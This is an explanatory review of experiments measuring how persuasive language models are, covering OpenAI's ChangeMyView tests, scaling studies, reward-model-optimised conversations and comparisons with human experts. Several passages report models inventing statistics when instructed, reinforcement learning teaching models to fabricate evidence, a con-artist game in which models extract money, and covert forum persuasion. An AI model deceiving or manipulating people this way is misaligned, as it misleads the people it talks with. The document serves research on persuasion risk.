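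### OpenAI's test on ChangeMyView

The first version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, the safety report for its o1 models, described a different test in September 2024. OpenAI collected posts from the ChangeMyView forum and persuasive human replies to them, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human graders then read a post with either a human or a model reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings in total. OpenAI did not post the models' replies on the forum, whereas other researchers later did post model replies there in a covert experiment.

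The result is a "percentile", the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. If ratings of human and model replies follow bell curves with the same spread, a score of 82% means that the model's average rating is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The percentile can't be converted into a persuasive effect, such as the share of minds changed, because the graders were not the people who had posted the opinions and didn't report whether their own views had changed.

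OpenAI has published these results:

| System card | Models | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1, first version (September 2024) | GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
| | o1-mini | 69.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| | o1-preview | 81.8% |
| o1, final version (December 2024) | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 | 80–90% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | 80–90% |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Deep research and earlier models | 80–90% |

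o1-mini gained at least ten points between the first two cards. In the December version, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company explains that it had switched to a newer GPT-4o and to the final version of o1-preview, but this doesn't account for the change in o1-mini. Small differences between cards are therefore weak evidence about the models.

The scores may also have stopped rising because of how OpenAI calculated them. Suppose the percentile compares individual ratings, and 15% of human replies get the top rating of 5. A model that always got a 5 would beat 85% of human replies and tie with the rest, for a score of 85%, or 92.5% if a tie counts as half a win. No model could then score above 95%, the threshold OpenAI set for "clear superhuman performance".

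In a second test, people saw two short political messages from different models and chose the one they would find more persuasive on social media. o1-preview beat GPT-4o 54% of the time in September. In December, the newer GPT-4o beat o1-preview, o1-mini and a version of o1 without safety training. That version won 47% of its comparisons, and the finished o1 refused the task. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that o3-mini also lost to GPT-4o. The o1 and o3 models were built to reason at length before answering. This made them much better at mathematics and programming but gave them little or no advantage in writing short political messages.

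OpenAI appears to have last used the ChangeMyView test on deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In the *Deep research System Card*, OpenAI announced that it was rethinking how to assess persuasion, because real influence also depends on how people personalise a message, spread it and repeat it. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published on 27 February 2025, omits the test, which relied on human graders, and keeps only two games between models. In one, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for two or three dollars, but deep research collected more money in total.

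In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tracks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles the risk instead through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk. The risk ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may still test persuasion for other purposes.

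### Whether larger models write more persuasive messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between models. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, from five families whose members differ mainly in size. The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples but did not train them to persuade. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of early 2024.

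Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read either one message, written by a model or a person, or no message, and then answered four questions about the issue. A message from a model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 percentage points. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which had proved persuasive in an earlier study.

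In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. This corresponds to 0.9 points for doubling a model's size and 2.9 points for making it ten times larger. Returns diminish quickly, since each further gain of 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters, but a logarithmic curve has no upper limit.

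An earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), relied on this logarithmic curve and still predicted an imminent ceiling. For the published paper, the researchers compared five curves in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which doesn't level off, predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points.

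The data favour the log-logistic curve only modestly. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for the power law. The main analysis assumed 300 billion parameters for each of the two largest models, whose sizes are secret. Assuming 1.7 trillion instead, as unconfirmed reports suggest, strengthened the case for a curve that levels off.

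Direct comparisons between models are similarly uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. If each model had about 1,000 readers and opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for each comparison would be about 2.2 points either way, so a real difference of 2 points could easily go undetected.

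### Why the returns diminished

The researchers then looked for a feature of the messages that might explain the advantage of larger models. A simple task-completion score significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. It gave one point each for writing legibly, staying on the topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 points or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language and emotional language did not significantly predict persuasiveness.

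Small models therefore seem to have done badly largely because they often failed to write a usable argument. The best models already had full marks for task completion, so they could not improve on that score. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they did not assign the scores at random, so task completion may just go along with some other quality they did not measure. Even if their explanation is correct, it covers only the improvement from incoherent to competent writing and leaves open how much better than competent a 200-word argument can be.

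The variation between messages suggests that selecting the best of several would have increased persuasion. After accounting for differences between issues and models, the true effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. By the best-of-k formula, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 messages with this spread would add 1.7 points with a weak scorer (ρ = 0.3) and 3.3 points with a better one (ρ = 0.6). Either gain is larger than the 1.25 points that the log-logistic curve predicts from making a model a hundred times bigger. The spread among messages from a single good model is probably smaller, because the 3.4 points may partly reflect failed messages from weak models.

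The study was not designed to find the best messages. Each message had at most 36 readers on average, so if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, each measured effect has a standard error of at least 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling on their curve at about 12 percentage points, but say it could be higher for models trained to persuade. They describe their result as a possible lower bound on what a single message can achieve.

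### Role-play and tailored messages

Better instructions might make a model more persuasive than greater size would. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more easily persuaded by someone who seems to share their politics. They had GPT-4 write in the language of Democrats or Republicans, without naming either party, and compared these messages with ordinary GPT-4 messages and with messages from professional political consultants. The 4,955 participants read arguments for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged.

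Imitating the reader's own party did not make GPT-4's messages significantly more or less persuasive. Compared with its ordinary messages, those in favour of a position were 1.2 points more persuasive and those against were 1.3 points less persuasive, but neither difference was statistically significant. The imitation may have been poor, since participants correctly identified the party only 46% of the time.

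GPT-4's ordinary messages were more persuasive than the consultants', by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against. But the whole advantage came from positions associated with the American right. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates and by 4.1 points when claiming that elections are rigged. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the left-leaning side of any issue. The comparison covered only three issues, and the consultants may have supplied weaker messages for the right, so the result doesn't establish a general advantage over experts.

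Tailoring a message to the individual reader has also brought little gain. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 readers' personal details as it wrote, and found no significant advantage over generic messages. In 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring with conversation in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

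1. a generic message;
2. a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs;
3. a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case;
4. a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which the model encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change.

One-sentence summaries of the arguments were similar across the four conditions, so the experiments mainly compared ways of delivering the same content. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive and had no significant effect on views about immigration.

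This may still be consistent with the 2025 finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversations are 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. If a static message has an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, an advantage of that size is only 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage that small. Their conversations were also short, and they note that longer ones might work differently.

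### Generated advertisements

Advertising researchers often ask people which text they prefer, a quicker method than measuring a change of opinion. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with advertisements for an invented phone in *LLM-Generated Ads*. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line slogans for people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. Of 400 people who chose among two of these slogans and two by human writers, 51.1% picked one by GPT-3.5.

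The second experiment used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 for the text and an image generator for the pictures. Each advertisement relied on one principle of persuasion, and 200 people compared each generated advertisement with a human one:

| Principle | Share preferring the generated advertisement |
|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% |
| Consensus (popularity) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (product features) | 59.5% |
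| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% |
| All four | 59.1% |

In this very small generate-and-test loop, the three models produced candidates and one of the researchers, a computer scientist with no training in advertising, chose which to use. Meguellati and colleagues argue that a professional would have chosen better, so the result is a lower bound, but that bound holds only for these advertisements. The experiment had 800 participants but only four pairs of advertisements, too few to show that generated advertisements are generally better than human-made ones. The pictures differed as well as the words, so it is unclear how much the text contributed.

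Participants who correctly identified the generated advertisement were 21.2 percentage points less likely to have chosen it. Meguellati and colleagues treat this as a penalty for being recognised as AI. However, participants were asked to identify it only after choosing, so some may have guessed that the advertisement they liked less was the generated one. The experiment also didn't measure whether either advertisement made people want the phone more than before.

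### What a flat curve can show

Single written arguments suit the early rounds of a generate-and-test loop because people can read one in a few minutes, without a model running live. The library team could screen 40 arguments this way, then spend the rest of its budget on a precise test of the best few. Asking readers which arguments they prefer would make screening cheaper, but the team would need to check that the preferred arguments also change readers' minds.

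A ranking of models by their single messages may not hold in conversation. A model that writes an excellent 200-word argument may be poor at answering objections, and another may show its strengths only when asked a difficult question. The 12-point ceiling in the scaling study also doesn't apply to conversation, because it is for one unoptimised message, read once.

When persuasion stops rising with model size, the cause could be the model, the format or the reader. The reader is probably not the cause, because conversation persuaded people more than static messages did in the 2025 experiments, which shows that people who read a static message could have been persuaded further. The models had not necessarily reached the limit of the format either. Dalmiere and colleagues more than doubled the effect of a model's written arguments by training it on persuasive examples, without making it larger.

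The library team could separate the three explanations with another experiment. They would have a small and a large model each write 100 arguments, then test the best argument from each on new readers. If the large model's argument did better, that would suggest the small model's ability was part of the limit. If the two did equally well, the team could randomly assign new participants either to read one of the winning arguments or to discuss the issue with the large model. A larger effect from conversation would suggest that the format was a limit. If conversation added nothing, a limit in the readers would be more plausible.

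## Optimised conversations tested on tens of thousands of people

Conversations may persuade people more than a single text can, but they cost more to test, so the number of participants often determines how much a study can show.

### Three cooperating agents and 33 people

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, looked for the upper limit of persuasion with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Each of the 33 participants went through six rounds on different topics, such as limits on space tourism. In two rounds, they read static messages, one written by a person and the other by the model. In the other four, they defended their own opinion against the model in a three-stage debate.

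The model debated in four ways. In the first it had plain instructions, in the second it was allowed to invent statistics and sources, and in the third it had the participant's personal details and personality scores. In the fourth, three copies of the model, called agents, discussed each reply in private. One suggested how to approach the participant, one supplied statistics to match, and one wrote the reply. When a teacher objected to content moderation, for instance, the first agent guessed that she feared censorship would hinder critical thinking. The second cited a survey in which 62% of users thought moderation led to healthier discussion, and the third used both points in its answer.

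| Version | Share who moved towards the argument | Average change on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a person | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| Text by the model | 45.9% | 0.72 |
| Debate, plain instructions | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Debate, invented statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate, personal details | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate, three agents | 51.0% | 1.15 |

The main result is that the three agents scored 51% and the human text 32%. With 33 people per version, each share has a margin of error of about 17 points. The 19-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 42 and includes zero. The three-agent version also had the highest of six noisy scores, so luck probably inflated its result. The model's own static text scored within about 5 points of the three-agent version. A study would need about 100 people per version to reliably detect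 a true difference of 19 points.

A larger sample would still not have shown why the three agents did well, because that version combined personal details, invented statistics and private discussion. Timm and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their firmest figure is the cost of a three-agent debate, which was less than half a cent, so $100 would pay for about 22,000 debates.

### A loop that learned from earlier conversations

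In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, enough to detect differences of less than one percentage point. Participants talked with 19 models about 707 policy positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They had to exchange at least two messages with the model and could exchange up to ten. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

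The three experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, amount to one long round of the generate-and-test loop:

1. **Collect conversations.** In the first experiment, 13 models tried to persuade people under eight different instructions, and the researchers recorded how far each person moved.
2. **Train a scorer.** They split 56,283 of these conversations into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. This reward model also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which kept it from fitting the noise in the main outcome too closely.
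3. **Choose the replies.** While the participant waited, the reward model picked the best of 12 candidates in the second experiment and the best of 20 in the third.
4. **Test the result.** Other participants, chosen at random, talked with the same models without the reward model.

The test used new ratings, so lucky scores from the first experiment could not inflate the result, but not all the participants were new. There were far more responses than participants, so many people took part more than once, and the researchers had probably trained the reward model on data from some of the people they later tested it on. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the test doesn't show how well the same reward model would work on a population that was not in its training data.

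### Choosing replies helped more than imitating them

The table shows the persuasive effect in percentage points, with and without the reward model. The results for the two Llama models come from the second experiment, and the rest come from the third.

| Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
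| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The open Llama models gained an average of 2.32 points, nearly a third of their original effect. The leading commercial models, or frontier models, gained an average of 0.63 points across the second and third experiments. They showed no gain in the second and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. The third experiment used more candidates per turn, but it also tested different models, so the extra candidates may not explain the larger gain.

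The result for the smallest model may matter most for safety. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, and with the reward model it was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So someone who wants a persuasive system doesn't need access to a leading company's model or a way around that company's safeguards. They do need a reward model, and building this one took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

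Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a simpler method, imitation. They picked conversations after which people's opinions had moved much further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict, and trained the Llama models on 9,270 of them. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Many of the chosen conversations were probably ordinary ones with people who happened to be easy to persuade. The reward model's training ratings were equally noisy, but they also covered unsuccessful conversations, so the model could learn how these differed from successful ones.

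Imitation worked much better for the written texts of Dalmiere and colleagues. Their model was at first barely more persuasive than a neutral text, so it had more to learn from good examples than the Llama models, which could already argue competently.

### Size, company training and personal details

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among the open models that the researchers prepared for conversation in the same way, which is the fairest comparison. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero.

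Post-training made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. On the study's curve, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.19 points. The March version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not identify the cause. Still, the finding means that an update can make an existing model considerably more persuasive, so a safety test of one version may not hold for the next.

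Personal details, such as age, party, trust in AI and the person's own explanation of their view, helped very little. The researchers tried adding them to the instructions, the imitation training and the reward model's input. The details added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. One reason may be that every conversation involves some tailoring even without these details, since people reveal their concerns as they reply.

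### What remained after a month

The first experiment compared conversations with GPT-4o to static messages from the same model, and questioned participants again a month later. The last column shows the percentage of the original effect that remained.

| Format | Immediate effect | After one month | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten selected issues | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% |
| Conversation, wider range of issues | 9.0 pp | 3.8 pp | 42% |
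| Static message, ten selected issues | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% |

Immediately afterwards, the conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than the static message. GPT-4.5 had a similar advantage of 3.6 points in the third experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that more than a third of the conversation's effect lasted a month. That is a substantial effect for a nine-minute conversation, but the static message's effect after a month was only 0.2 points smaller, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way.

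The lasting advantage of conversation could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about 2 points. This weakens the case that conversation has a much higher upper limit than text, though it may have one when researchers measure opinions straight away. The follow-up came before the reward model existed, so it is unknown whether the gains from choosing among replies last.

### All the levers at once

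The experiments tested each method across many combinations of the others. Hackenburg and colleagues used these data to estimate what a persuader would achieve by combining the best of everything:

1. They trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how far people would move under each combination of model, post-training, instruction and personalisation.
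2. Using cross-fitting, they picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.
3. They compared the opinions that those 500 participants actually reported with those of the control group.

The optimised conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the position at the start, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The researchers picked the conversations by their settings rather than by how much participants had moved, so the estimate avoids most of the winner's curse. Judging by the precision of similar groups in the study, a sample of 500 people gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

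The choice of model and the instructions given to it account for nearly all of the 15.9 points. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 points when told to supply facts and evidence, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 15.4. Those figures average over conversations with and without the reward model and personal details. A campaign could therefore have come close to the study's maximum by picking a good commercial model and giving it a paragraph of instructions.

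Dropouts may have raised the estimated effects slightly. In the second experiment, 4.9% of people assigned to GPT-4.5 left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Some may have left because they disliked being argued with. If everyone who left the third experiment had kept their original opinion, the effect of GPT-4.5 with the facts instruction would fall from 15.5 to 14.9 points.

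### Why 15.9 points is not a ceiling

The estimate covers only the combinations that the researchers tried. For example, the reward model compared only responses written under the same instruction, so it could pick the best of 20 stories but could not replace a story with a statistic when the person seemed to want evidence.

Generating more candidates would probably not have helped the strongest models much. The best-of-k formula gives a rough estimate of the gain if the whole conversation is treated as one choice. Going from 12 candidates to 100 would raise the gain for the Llama models from 2.3 to about 3.6 points. For the commercial models in the third experiment, going from 20 to 100 would raise it from 0.8 to only 1.1 points. A better scorer or more varied replies would be more promising.

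The loop also ran only once. The researchers did not retrain the reward model on the conversations it had helped to produce, so it never learned which of the replies it scored highly were less persuasive than predicted. Nor did they use reinforcement learning, which greatly increased persuasion in simulated trials but taught models to fabricate evidence. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, several generations ago.

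All of this suggests that the true limit for a conversation of this kind is higher than 15.9 points. But participants had agreed to discuss an assigned issue and were paid for their time, so we can infer little from this figure about how often a model would get someone's attention in the first place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one open conversation in a survey had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

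### More facts, more persuasion

The eight instructions differed in how many factual claims they produced. These are the results of the third experiment, with the effect of each instruction measured against the plain request to be as persuasive as possible:

| Instruction | Difference in effect | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.8 pp | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.9 pp | 12.4 |
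| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.2 pp | 12.8 |
| Plain request | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 pp | 6.9 |
| Show that others agree | −0.9 pp | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.8 pp | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −3.5 pp | 2.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. They estimate that it explains 44% of the differences in persuasion among all the conditions they tested, and 75% among those with commercial models. Consistent with this, the reward model made the Llama models both more persuasive and more likely to cite facts, although nobody had designed it to favour facts.

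GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts largely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced the counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. In their 2026 study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who made more claims were also more persuasive, so the pattern isn't unique to machines.

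This is good evidence that facts matter, but it doesn't prove that each added fact changes minds. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to supply evidence may also sound more confident or answer objections more directly. The instruction to show that others agree produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the plain request, yet was less persuasive. Claims about what other people think may be less persuasive than claims about the policy itself.

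The models also benefited unequally. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the seven other instructions combined, and the second is for the instruction to supply facts:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 pp |
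| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 pp |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 13 fewer. With the facts instruction, GPT-4.5 made 14 more claims and gained 5 points, while Grok-3 made 22 more and gained 2.8. The benefit of further claims may shrink somewhere above 20, or Grok-3's claims may have been less relevant or less believable. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the number of claims is not enough to predict how persuasive a model will be.

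### Why persuasive models were less accurate

The same table shows that accuracy fell for all four models as they supplied more facts. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate.

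In the 500 conversations behind the maximum estimate, the models made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive settings therefore produced nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The evidence favours the view that falsehoods are a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what makes these models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever this would work better than the truth, its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary facts instruction, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.3 points. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which limits what the test can show. The model either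 ignored much of the instruction or was already inventing a good deal, so it remains unknown how persuasive a model that lied constantly would be.

A comparison across all the conditions gave a similar result. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, but the gain was 0.30 points smaller if the claim was inaccurate, which left almost no gain. Inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion in any experiment once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. These are correlations, and weaker models may both make more mistakes and argue less well.

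Accuracy and persuasiveness also seem to be separable, because imitation training made the Llama models' claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. Most plausibly, models pushed to give more facts run out of accurate ones and start making false claims. If so, a company that makes its models more accurate should not expect them to become less persuasive. The most persuasive model might be one that can make 25 relevant claims and get them all right.

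### When the same instruction backfires

A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that instructing models to supply facts does not always help them persuade people. It tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The models argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

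Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who took the model's side after the conversation, so their percentage points aren't comparable with the average movements on a 0–100 scale in the British experiments. On college fees, conversations with the August models increased support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a 30–60 second video of a human advocate.

Half of the conversations used the same facts instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, and half used a plain request to persuade. The table shows the increase in the share of people taking the model's side:

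| Model | Plain request | Supply facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

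The loss for OpenAI's models is the most striking result because it was large in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain. In August they were small enough to be due to chance, although there were also gains for both in November.

To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no measurable association with how far people moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact their state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 made unusually many of them after the plain request. This may explain its success, but the influence could also run the other way, because a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, and more likely to argue back when they resist. For this reason, the researchers warn against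 treating the associations as causal.

The two studies might disagree partly because people knew some issues better than others. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, many of them obscure, while most Americans have already heard arguments about the minimum wage. New facts may help less when people know a subject well. Even in the British study, the debate instruction did slightly better than the facts instruction when people discussed the ten selected issues in the first experiment. But familiarity cannot explain why the same instruction helped Claude and hurt GPT-5 on the same two issues. That difference must come from how each model carried out the instruction.

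The choice of instruction also changes which model looks most persuasive. Averaged over both instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 18.7 points to 15.6, and Chen and colleagues rank Claude first. With the better instruction for each model, the two are almost level, at 20.3 and 20.4. A safety team that had tested GPT-5 only with the best instruction from the 2025 study would have measured 11.0 points, about half of what the model achieved when simply asked to persuade. Researchers looking for the upper limit of persuasiveness therefore have to test several instructions again with every new model.

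## Expert human persuaders as a yardstick

A persuasive effect of 15 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. If the best human persuaders managed 20 points, the AI would clearly have room to improve. If they managed 8, the AI's result would show that people can be persuaded further than human experts persuade them. Most early contests pitted AI against amateurs, so they provide little information about how it compares with experts.

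### Early contests against amateurs

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on subjects such as school uniforms. A computer assigned each person a side and paired them with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

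When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons (1.81 ÷ 2.81), leaving out ties, which is the study's best-known figure. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 led by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. Without the details, its odds were only 22% higher, which could easily be chance.

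The original paper concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). This result is closer to that of the British experiments of 2025, in which personal details added less than half a point.

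The debate format also affected the results because participants had to defend the side they were given. Their views tended to harden in favour of that side in every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had their personal details, so GPT-4's lead came partly from avoiding this hardening.

Persuaders try harder when they are paid for results. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by steering them to a particular answer. For each question, a computer decided at random whether the persuader should argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly:

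| Persuader | Arguing for the correct answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Overall, people chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a paid human. A persuader with no influence would have scored about 50%, because persuaders had to argue for the correct answer on half the questions and the wrong one on the other half. Claude therefore raised the rate by about 17.5 percentage points, nearly twice the humans' 9.9.

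Claude's lead shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. People seem to have learned to trust it less. After they confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, while a similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did not differ significantly from the earlier human persuaders overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

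The human persuaders in the quiz were not very strong competition for Claude. Although they were paid, they evidently weren't thorough, writing an average of 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates and an early version of the quiz study. It found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The average was g = 0.02, where g is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, AI leads by half a point, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 2 points.

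That average is a poor guide to any particular contest, because chance could not explain about three-quarters of the variation between results. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used static messages. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and subject together, conversations came out well ahead of static messages. But the analysis also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that 12 results were too few to separate the effects of these three factors. The finding of parity applies to early models, mostly against non-expert opponents.

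### Finding stronger opponents

For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the most persuasive people they could recruit. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants chatted by text with a stranger or an AI about one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

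The AI faced four kinds of human persuader:

- **Random laypeople** came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.
- **Selected laypeople** had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** had competed at world championship level. They chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each.
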